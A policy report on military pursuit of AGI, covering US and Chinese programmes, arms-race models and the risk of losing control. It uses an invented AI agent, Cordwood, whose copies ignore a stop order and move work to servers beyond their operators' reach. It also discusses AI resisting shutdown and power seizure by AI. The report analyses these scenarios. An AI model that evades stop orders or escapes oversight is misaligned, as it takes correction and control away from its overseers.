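# Military pursuit of artificial general intelligence and the risk of losing human control

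## What a military AGI programme is, and what losing control would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and governments have begun to treat it as a possible source of military power. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for systems that might achieve it. There is also concern that humans could lose control of such a programme, because the technology might act against its operators' instructions or the institutions around it might lose the ability to stop.

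### Where people draw the line

The Commission described AGI as matching or exceeding human ability in all cognitive domains, and added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers would call a system that met the second condition a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, describes the Commission's AGI proposal as a project to build superintelligence.

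Other definitions are less demanding. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) said AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". That July the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Mike Rounds, introduced a bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. The definition in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) required only the "potential" to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Congress then passed a reworked version inside the annual defence act. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), uses "artificial general intelligence" several times but does not define it. It also adds an instruction, absent from the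 original bill, to assess whether humans can override AI.

Researchers mostly want a definition they can measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and splits general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, following a model that psychologists use for human abilities. It scores AI systems using tests adapted from human ones. In the 2025 results, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. These scores may matter little to a defence ministry, since a system that forgets last month's conversation could still be superb at finding flaws in an enemy's software. Mitre's opening example was a model equal to a million programmers of top-1-percent skill, which would alarm any government even if it could do nothing else.

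*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much and nobody has agreed on the tasks or the resources allowed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the division between narrow and general with five levels of generality. Commercial and strategic interests also shape definitions. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted to their own roadmap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences over what would count as AGI. A government that sets out to reach AGI first has therefore not said what it would have to achieve, and a military programme without an agreed end point has few natural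 occasions to stop.

American politics has since made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead. The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that US law already gave the old one, so a federal report on Super Intelligence may concern ordinary software. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, though it requires the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition within 60 days.

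In the same month, members of Congress introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence". The proposed ban, which is not law, covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields and any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's article *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Senator Rounds's bill would have called the first kind AGI.

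### Buying, directing and owning

Governments can involve themselves in AGI to very different degrees, and the lightest involvement is buying commercial models. Congress wrote the US defence act for 2026 on the assumption that the Pentagon uses such models. One section calls for department-wide standards of performance, testing and security for AI that the Pentagon develops or procures (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, note that the assessment framework covers models the Pentagon already uses. A buyer can reject a product or cancel a contract, but the company still decides what to train next.

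Directing private laboratories goes further. The Commission's proposal falls into this category despite its name, because the state would set the goal and the pace while private firms did the work. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the top grade in a federal system that moves defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

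The state is most heavily involved when it owns a single national project. The Commission's report cites Project 596, the national effort through which China developed an atomic bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the AI equivalent as a compound in the American desert, stocked with chips under emergency production powers, and they attribute the idea to the Commission. The Commission's recommendation lists contracts and priority ratings but does not mention a compound. The difference between a directed programme and a national project matters for control, because a minister who wants to halt a directed programme has to deal with companies that have their own owners and plans, whereas a national project is controlled by the state alone.

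This report distinguishes state-run programmes from militarised ones. A state-run programme is AGI development that a government owns or directs. A militarised programme has aims, funding or rules that come mainly from defence or intelligence needs, whoever employs the engineers. A health ministry could run a civilian AGI project, and a private company that depends on intelligence contracts could run a militarised one. In 2025 Mitre said one of the government's difficulties was that it was not developing the technology itself.

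### One invented programme and three failures

Suppose a defence ministry pays two companies to build Cordwood, an AI agent that defends military networks and plans cyber operations. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. Several thousand copies of Cordwood run in a guarded data centre. A colonel commands the operators, a director manages the contracts, and a minister is accountable for the whole programme.

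One night the operators tell the copies to stop probing a neighbouring country's networks, but some carry on. Their training rewarded finished tasks, and they have moved part of the work to rented servers that the operators cannot reach. This is loss of control over a system, in which an AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. If the copies had probed the wrong network but halted on command, the operators would still have been in control. The fault would have been misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its designers or operators want. Mitre treats misalignment as a step towards loss of control. In its account, a misaligned AGI causes unintended harm, and in the extreme case its objectives give it a reason to resist being turned off.

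Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI systems that do the research to build their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a world-class researcher but works about 100 times faster than a human. Even if this sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and overseers would have a tenth of the usual time to check each step. They call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if the process runs at full speed, because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Both reasons are serious, but they do not provide a measured probability.

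Now suppose that Cordwood obeys every order. The minister has read the test results and wants a six-month pause. The director replies that a rival is close behind, the companies have already hired for the next stage, and the colleagues whose votes she needs are not cleared to read the results. Work continues. This is loss of control over a programme, where development goes on even though those formally in charge would stop or redirect it if they could.

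Recklessness by senior officials is different from loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Officials who take the larger gamble may be making a terrible decision, but they could still reverse it. Control is lost when an order to stop would no longer work, and outsiders will rarely know whether it would until someone gives one.

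People can also lose control of a military AI gradually, even if it never disobeys them. They keep formal authority but hand over so many decisions that they can no longer judge or reverse them. Suppose a system drafts reports in its first year. By the third year, it ranks threats and proposes responses. By the sixth, each officer signs off on several hundred proposals a shift, and the people who once planned such operations by hand have retired.

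Hendrycks and colleagues explain the mechanism mostly through the economy. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. They lose the skills to take over again, and switching the AI off becomes like shutting down a power grid, which is possible but ruinous. The authors treat the military case more briefly, arguing that a force that gave up its AI would be outmatched, so no government dares to do it. The process depends on automation bringing an advantage at each step, and a force could slow it by keeping trained staff and practising without the system. The override that Congress asked the Pentagon to study would not be enough on its own, because an officer who cannot tell a bad proposal from a good one has no reason to use it.

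Deliberate misuse is different from loss of control. If the colonel orders Cordwood to black out a city's hospitals and it does so, the system has worked as intended and the crime is his. The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately sets an AI loose. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as loss of control, because a person who releases a capable agent without safeguards may be unable to call it back. The event is easier to understand as misuse up to the release, and as loss of control over a system once the agent stops obeying the person who released it.

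The last case to set apart is a seizure of power. Suppose the director and five colleagues hold the only credentials that command Cordwood, and they use it to spy on the cabinet, blackmail judges and stay in office. The cabinet has lost control of the programme, as in the story of the failed pause, but this time other people control it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. This case differs from a disobedient system because the remedies can conflict. Making Cordwood perfectly obedient would solve the colonel's problem with the runaway copies, but it would also make the system more useful to the six conspirators.

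### Where the risk sits among military concerns

Mitre's testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, sorts the national security implications of AGI into five problems. "Wonder weapons" are sudden capabilities that give the first owner a decisive edge, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot respond with one of its own. "Systemic shifts" change the balance of power more slowly, as militaries adopt AGI at scale and it alters trade-offs such as the one between centralised and decentralised command. "Empowered nonexperts" are people whom an AI guides through making a dangerous weapon. "Artificial entities" are systems autonomous enough to count as actors, and this category includes loss of control. "Instability" is the danger that the pursuit of AGI itself leads to conflict, through rumours and misjudgements about rivals.

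Loss of control is therefore only part of one of the five problems, and that part covers only a system that resists its operators. The list omits a programme that its own minister cannot halt, though the rivalry described under "instability" could produce one. It also omits gradual loss of control, which would most likely result from the large-scale adoption that Mitre discusses under "systemic shifts". The testimony is a checklist for planners and gives no probabilities. In the video that RAND published with it, Mitre says the government should have plans ready for a loss-of-control scenario.

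Progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, Mitre warns in remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In the case of Cordwood, a ministry that fears a rival's wonder weapon might give its own system wider access and less testing, which would protect it from the rival but make the system more likely to escape its operators.

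### Five questions for comparing technologies

Armed forces have slower ways than AGI to become more capable. They can hand tasks to AI agents one by one, connect soldiers to machines through brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it), or use bioengineering, the deliberate alteration of living things. These approaches can be compared with AGI using five questions.

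The pace of capability change matters relative to how fast people can check the results. Regulators have time to think when a technology advances one clinical trial at a time, but a tenfold acceleration of AI research would strain any review board.

The ministry can start another thousand copies of Cordwood as soon as it has the chips, and anyone who steals the files can do the same. By contrast, a surgeon has to fit each brain implant separately. Biological technologies vary in how easily they can be copied, but an engineered pathogen multiplies by itself.

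Deleting a program is easy while every copy is in one building and nobody depends on it. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear an irreversible loss of control, in which people cannot return to a safer configuration.

When faults show up in small tests, engineers have time to act before the faults cause harm. But the worst faults of a very capable system might appear only in tests large enough to be dangerous themselves. Rival governments have a related difficulty because, as Mitre stresses, they will react to the capabilities they believe the other side has.

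The colonel, the companies or the minister might be able to halt Cordwood. Hendrycks and colleagues add foreign states, which they expect to threaten sabotage against any project that seems close to dominance. Who can halt it also depends on what has gone wrong. The colonel's stop command does nothing to copies on servers he cannot reach, and her own director may resist the minister's order. After six years of growing dependence on Cordwood, the minister could still have it switched off, but the ministry would then have to rely on staff who no longer know how to defend its networks.

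## What governments are building and buying

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has acknowledged a military programme to build AGI. The armed forces of both countries want the most capable AI they can get and look to civilian companies for it. American policy is easy to misread because officials and advisers have produced a call for a new Manhattan Project, a law that mentions AGI, a request for $46 billion of government-owned AI infrastructure and a "Super Intelligence Force". Of these, Congress has passed only the law, which creates a committee.

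### A recommendation and a committee

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" is still only advice. The Commission reports to Congress and cannot sign contracts with AI companies, so its plan needed legislation. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, was more cautious. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on Pentagon use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a team to assess AI models, a task force on isolated test environments and a committee on advanced AI, but no national AGI project.

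One argument against such a project is that China would respond to it. In the RAND interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre said a crash programme makes perfect sense for a country that cares only about keeping its lead, but it might also spur China to race, which would make the world less stable. He said a moratorium would deal with the danger of a runaway system but might let China or another country get ahead.

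Section 1535 of the act provides for the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents and computer chips modelled on the brain, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI.

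None of this authorises the Pentagon to build AGI. But the committee must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that advanced AI would require, so its report is a likely place for officials to argue for a larger programme. The report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part and may add a classified annex. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

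The law required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked him for a staff briefing on the plans. As of 30 June, no public document showed that Hegseth had established the committee or that it had met, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). This is weak evidence of inaction, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step.

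Basumallik and colleagues are also unsure how much the committee could achieve. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and it only has to meet every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. Its members run large parts of the military and could delegate the work to subordinates with less power to settle disputes. However, similar committees have pushed the Pentagon into action on software and autonomous systems, and regular questions from even a few members of Congress could help this one.

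### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's policy is to use commercial AI quickly and widely. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy that aims for an "AI-first" fighting force across the department. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, quotes the strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

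The secretary set this policy, and he or a successor could change it without Congress. It is also in tension with the defence act, which tells the department to weigh the disadvantages of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it sets security rules for contractors. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, and they suggest Congress may have to keep pressing for a rigorous comparison.

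The most visible result of the push is GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform that gives staff access to advanced commercial AI. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that the Pentagon has mandated the platform's use and created a task force that places technical experts in operational units. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform and that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before it arrived.

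MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported those figures, which imply a 25-fold increase. The official responsible for AI adoption gave them while arguing against a slowdown, and a weekly user might be a planner who depends on the system or a clerk who asked it one question. The figures are good evidence that the Pentagon has made AI part of ordinary work, but they have little bearing on whether it is trying to create AGI.

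In spring 2026 the Pentagon also announced agreements with seven companies to use AI on secret work, such as planning operations and choosing targets for weapons. *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, lists them as SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and a start-up called Reflection. Anthropic is not among them because of a dispute with the Pentagon. Unnamed sources had earlier told the news site The Information that Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified systems. The Pentagon's announcement is firmer evidence than that leak, but the list of partners does not show what each contract allows.

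In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The defence act had already required a Pentagon team to write its own guidelines for choosing models, on a timetable that runs into 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the two efforts would fit together.

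Under these arrangements the Pentagon remains a buyer, but it is large enough to influence what the companies offer. Stanley said the Pentagon wants to use the American laboratories' "commercial dominance" for its own objectives.

### Money and laws still in Congress

The largest step towards state ownership is the Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request to Congress for $46 billion of government-owned AI infrastructure, reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The same request included about $17 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $53.6 billion for drone production. Infrastructure on this scale could run commercial models on secret networks or train new state-owned models. The purpose is not clear from the sum alone, so this is not necessarily the budget of an AGI project.

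Congress may not provide the money. The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority. House appropriators called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defence budget, with an emphasis on munitions, missile defence and autonomous systems.

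The fiscal 2027 defence act was also unfinished late in the year. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved its version on 4 June. By 17 November the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and Republicans were about to lose control of both, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). There was also a growing chance, according to the same article, that the Pentagon would spend the whole year on a stopgap budget. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

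The early drafts deal mostly with the use of AI and its failures. A House Armed Services Committee draft lists one section on a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another on a framework for deploying models rapidly. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from March 2026, addresses AGI more directly. One proposal would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Another would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI. These were suggestions for the bill, and neither would require the Pentagon to build AGI.

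### Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The names of two other American initiatives suggest something closer to the Commission's idea. In his November 2025 order for the first, the Genesis Mission, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission's stated purpose is scientific. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that federal agencies are to work with technology companies and universities to turn government data into discoveries.

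The Energy Department has a central role in the mission. Its secretary, Chris Wright, and other officials met representatives of 24 technology companies that December, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, according to Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. The department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it could apply the results to military work without creating a new institution. That possibility is a reason to watch the mission, but its declared aims do not make it a militarised programme.

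The second initiative is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name follows his order that agencies call ordinary AI "Super Intelligence". The Force "will not function as an AI research laboratory", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

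The group's first task is to write a report for the president within 120 days. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. It will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which drew on media accounts of the group's charter. The group will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

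Trump's announcement gave the group no stated authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The charter would let the group continue past 120 days or pass its work to a government agency, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That shows a senior intelligence official sees AI as a race, but it does not commit the government to building AGI.

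The administration has also begun to regulate powerful models. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, after a letter he signed led to the removal of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as a licensing system that could eventually extend to other laboratories. The same month, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of advanced models, and they finished the design by the August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that an earlier plan would have had companies share models with intelligence and other agencies up to 90 days before release.

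### China's plans and purchases

Much less is public about military AI in China, and the debate over Beijing's aims depends heavily on civilian documents. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, a body of senior Communist Party leaders, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes the chatbots that were then attracting wide attention. English translators have to choose between the two meanings, and their choice can make the same sentence look like evidence of a race to AGI or support for a growing industry.

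The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set more specific targets of over 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. They direct officials to put AI into factories, hospitals and public services, where they can measure the results. China could meet these targets with systems well short of AGI, and people who think Beijing mainly wants applied AI regard the plan as strong evidence for their view.

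Others believe China is pursuing AGI itself. Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards it. The stated goals of some Chinese companies give this view some support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said much the same of Alibaba in 2025. But American companies have announced similar goals without their research becoming a government programme, so a company's goal doesn't prove what its government intends. Company goals may be somewhat stronger evidence in China, where the Party has more power to redirect private firms. Beijing could use that power to change course quickly, but having it is not evidence that Beijing has already done so.

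Purchasing records give a more direct view of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that private companies and universities were winning work alongside the large state-owned defence groups. The notices record orders for particular products and services, so they are much better evidence of applied military AI than of a search for AGI. They are also incomplete, since the PLA has no reason to advertise its most secret work.

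CNAS adds that the PLA has sought to bring Chinese large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into its command and intelligence systems. Like the Pentagon, it is adapting models that grew out of civilian research. The available evidence therefore suggests that China's military is mainly pursuing applied AI, but it is much less clear what its leaders would do if AGI seemed close. In Section 1535, American lawmakers required an assessment of whether adversaries are pursuing AGI.

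### How deeply each state is involved

Buying, directing and owning are useful categories here, but several of the American initiatives consist only of planning or regulation. The table lists the basis of each case separately from the kind of government involvement.

| Case | Basis in late 2026 | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's AGI proposal | Advice to Congress | Directing, if Congress adopted it |
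| Section 1535 committee | Enacted law, without its own budget | Planning |
| GenAI.mil and the classified agreements | Pentagon policy and agreements | Buying |
| $46 billion for AI infrastructure | Budget request | Owning the hardware |
| Genesis Mission | Presidential order | Directing research for scientific aims |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | Coordinating policy |
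| Export controls on Anthropic | Commerce Department action | Regulating |
| China's AI Plus guidelines | State policy | Directing civilian adoption |
| PLA contracts | Procurement notices | Buying |

The United States is therefore mainly a buyer of military AI, with growing power over the companies that supply it. China's government directs its civilian AI industry more closely, but its military also appears to be mainly a buyer. On the public evidence, neither country has a state-run or militarised AGI programme. That would change for the United States if the Pentagon paid a laboratory to train a model to the Pentagon's specifications, or developed one itself in government-owned data centres. Trump could order some steps in that direction, but a project on the Commission's scale would need money from Congress.

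A secret programme is harder to rule out. Outsiders would probably notice an attempt to match the leading companies because of the chips, electricity and researchers it would require. A smaller team adapting a commercial model on a classified network could escape attention far more easily. The defence act's new system for assessing AI might not cover that team's work either. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the mandatory assessments, due by January 2028, apply only to systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and exclude those still in research or testing.

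## How rivalry between states can cut safety work

Governments can behave as if they were racing to build AGI even without an acknowledged programme. A government that expects a rival to build it first has a reason to spend less time on testing, containment and other work that makes an AI safer but slower to build. Hegseth's strategy for the Pentagon already treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which rivalry alone can make disaster likely, even though every team is rational and wants to avoid it.

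### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that cuts its safety from 0.9 to 0.6 raises its score by 0.3, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is 40 percent instead of 10 percent.

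A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the ministry behind Cordwood is racing one foreign project, both sides know each other's capabilities, and the ministry is ahead by d. If the ministry chooses safety s, the foreign team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Its chance of building a successful AI is then just under s − d, and that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If the foreign team stays behind, the ministry succeeds with probability s. The foreign team values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

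s − d > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > d/e. The ministry can therefore afford safety of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit without the algebra and assume that the leader uses all of it. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The follower sets its safety d below the leader's, so a leader that became more careful would lose.

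With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the foreign team could win with safety just under 0.2, and that win would be worth about 0.2 to it. A win by the ministry is also worth 0.2 to the foreign team (0.4 × 0.5), so the team has no reason to overtake.

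Only the hostility changes across the three rows, while the technology and the lead stay the same. The paper assumes that every team is equally hostile, but its derivation uses only the follower's hostility, so a leader's margin for safety depends on how much the follower fears its victory. A government that promises to use AI to dominate its rivals makes that margin smaller.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

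The leading team's advantage can vary, so the paper also averages over many possible races. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more capability matters relative to skimping on precautions, and the lower the risk. The paper then compares three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Putting µ = 2 and full enmity into its formulas gives these probabilities of disaster.

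| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. Further information can sometimes reduce the danger, although the paper's abstract claims that danger rises the more the teams know. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 percent when all capabilities are public.

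Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this setting, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

The authors suggest merging teams and building trust between them. A national project that combined American laboratories would reduce the number of teams, but it might also alarm China and increase the enmity between the two countries, which matters most. Secrecy keeps teams ignorant of one another, which lowers the risk in the model, but the authors acknowledge that it also makes trust harder to build.

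### How far the model applies

The model can show the direction of rivalry's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a lead of 0.2 or an enmity of 0.5. Even the direction depends on simplifications. The paper lists several, including equal enmity, exact knowledge of capabilities and a jump straight to the equilibrium. It also excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a government that preferred catastrophe to a rival's victory.

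In the model, capability is a matter of luck, so no team can improve its position by investing more or stealing a rival's work. A losing team also cannot attack the leader. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, point out that the model also leaves out government regulation, which could change what the teams do, and safety work that makes a system perform better. For example, if officers refuse to use an agent that ignores orders, its builders have a selfish reason to make it obedient. The race would then harm that kind of safety work less than work on rare faults that customers never see.

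There is some evidence that competition leads companies to cut safety work. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage discusses it in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. He also reports that outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

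Better testing procedures could explain part of that change. Brundage argues that they cannot explain all of it, because if they did, fewer known faults would reach the public. He cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users. This is reasonable evidence that companies cut safety work under pressure. It is weaker evidence about defence ministries, which do not compete for customers but may fear losing a war.

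### The Manhattan Trap

The race model assumes, without explanation, that losing is bad. Advocates of a national project usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or disarm every rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing self-defeating. They also assume that governments understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first.

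The advantage would be decisive only if the leader's capabilities jumped too quickly for others to catch up and its AI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence rather than ordinary AGI, which might spread gradually through many economies and leave rival armies roughly level.

If a rival government believes the advantage is real, it has a motive to attack before the leading state finishes building AGI. Waiting would leave it vulnerable to that state, while a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, by missile or cyberattack, might not start an all-out war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage to stop the leading state from finishing.

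Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a project might avoid attack by a rival and find problems with all of them. A rival might not attack because it had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then nobody would need to race against it. Secrecy would be hard to keep, since a rival could watch the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. A rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. The leader would also lose its advantage if spies could copy the work, and if they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to use force.

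A state that is behind in the race would not necessarily attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the race would have to give leaders a motive for war and deterrence would also have to fail. China might prefer to let American companies pay for the breakthrough, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly went to war, but players in a war game do not risk their own cities. Mueller stresses that what a rival's leaders believe matters most, so they might attack to prevent a decisive advantage that the technology could never have delivered.

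The argument about losing control has two parts, and the one about severity is stronger. An AI able to overpower every army would threaten the country that built it if its operators could no longer stop it. This follows almost directly from the premise of decisive advantage, as long as the AI can still use its abilities after it escapes their control.

The claim that loss of control is likely depends on further assumptions. One state can gain a decisive lead before others can react only if capabilities rise very fast near the end of the race, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research. Control methods that worked on earlier systems may then fail on much stronger ones, and engineers would have little time to invent replacements. Competing states would also move people and computing power from safety work to capabilities, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

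Katzke and Futerman claim that losing control is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it does not, but they take no position on the overall probability. Their claim is plausible, but it depends on safety research failing to keep pace with capabilities. If AI systems accelerated work on control as much as work on capabilities, a fast rise in capabilities would be less dangerous than they suggest. A race makes such equal acceleration less likely because it encourages governments to use the available systems for capabilities work first.

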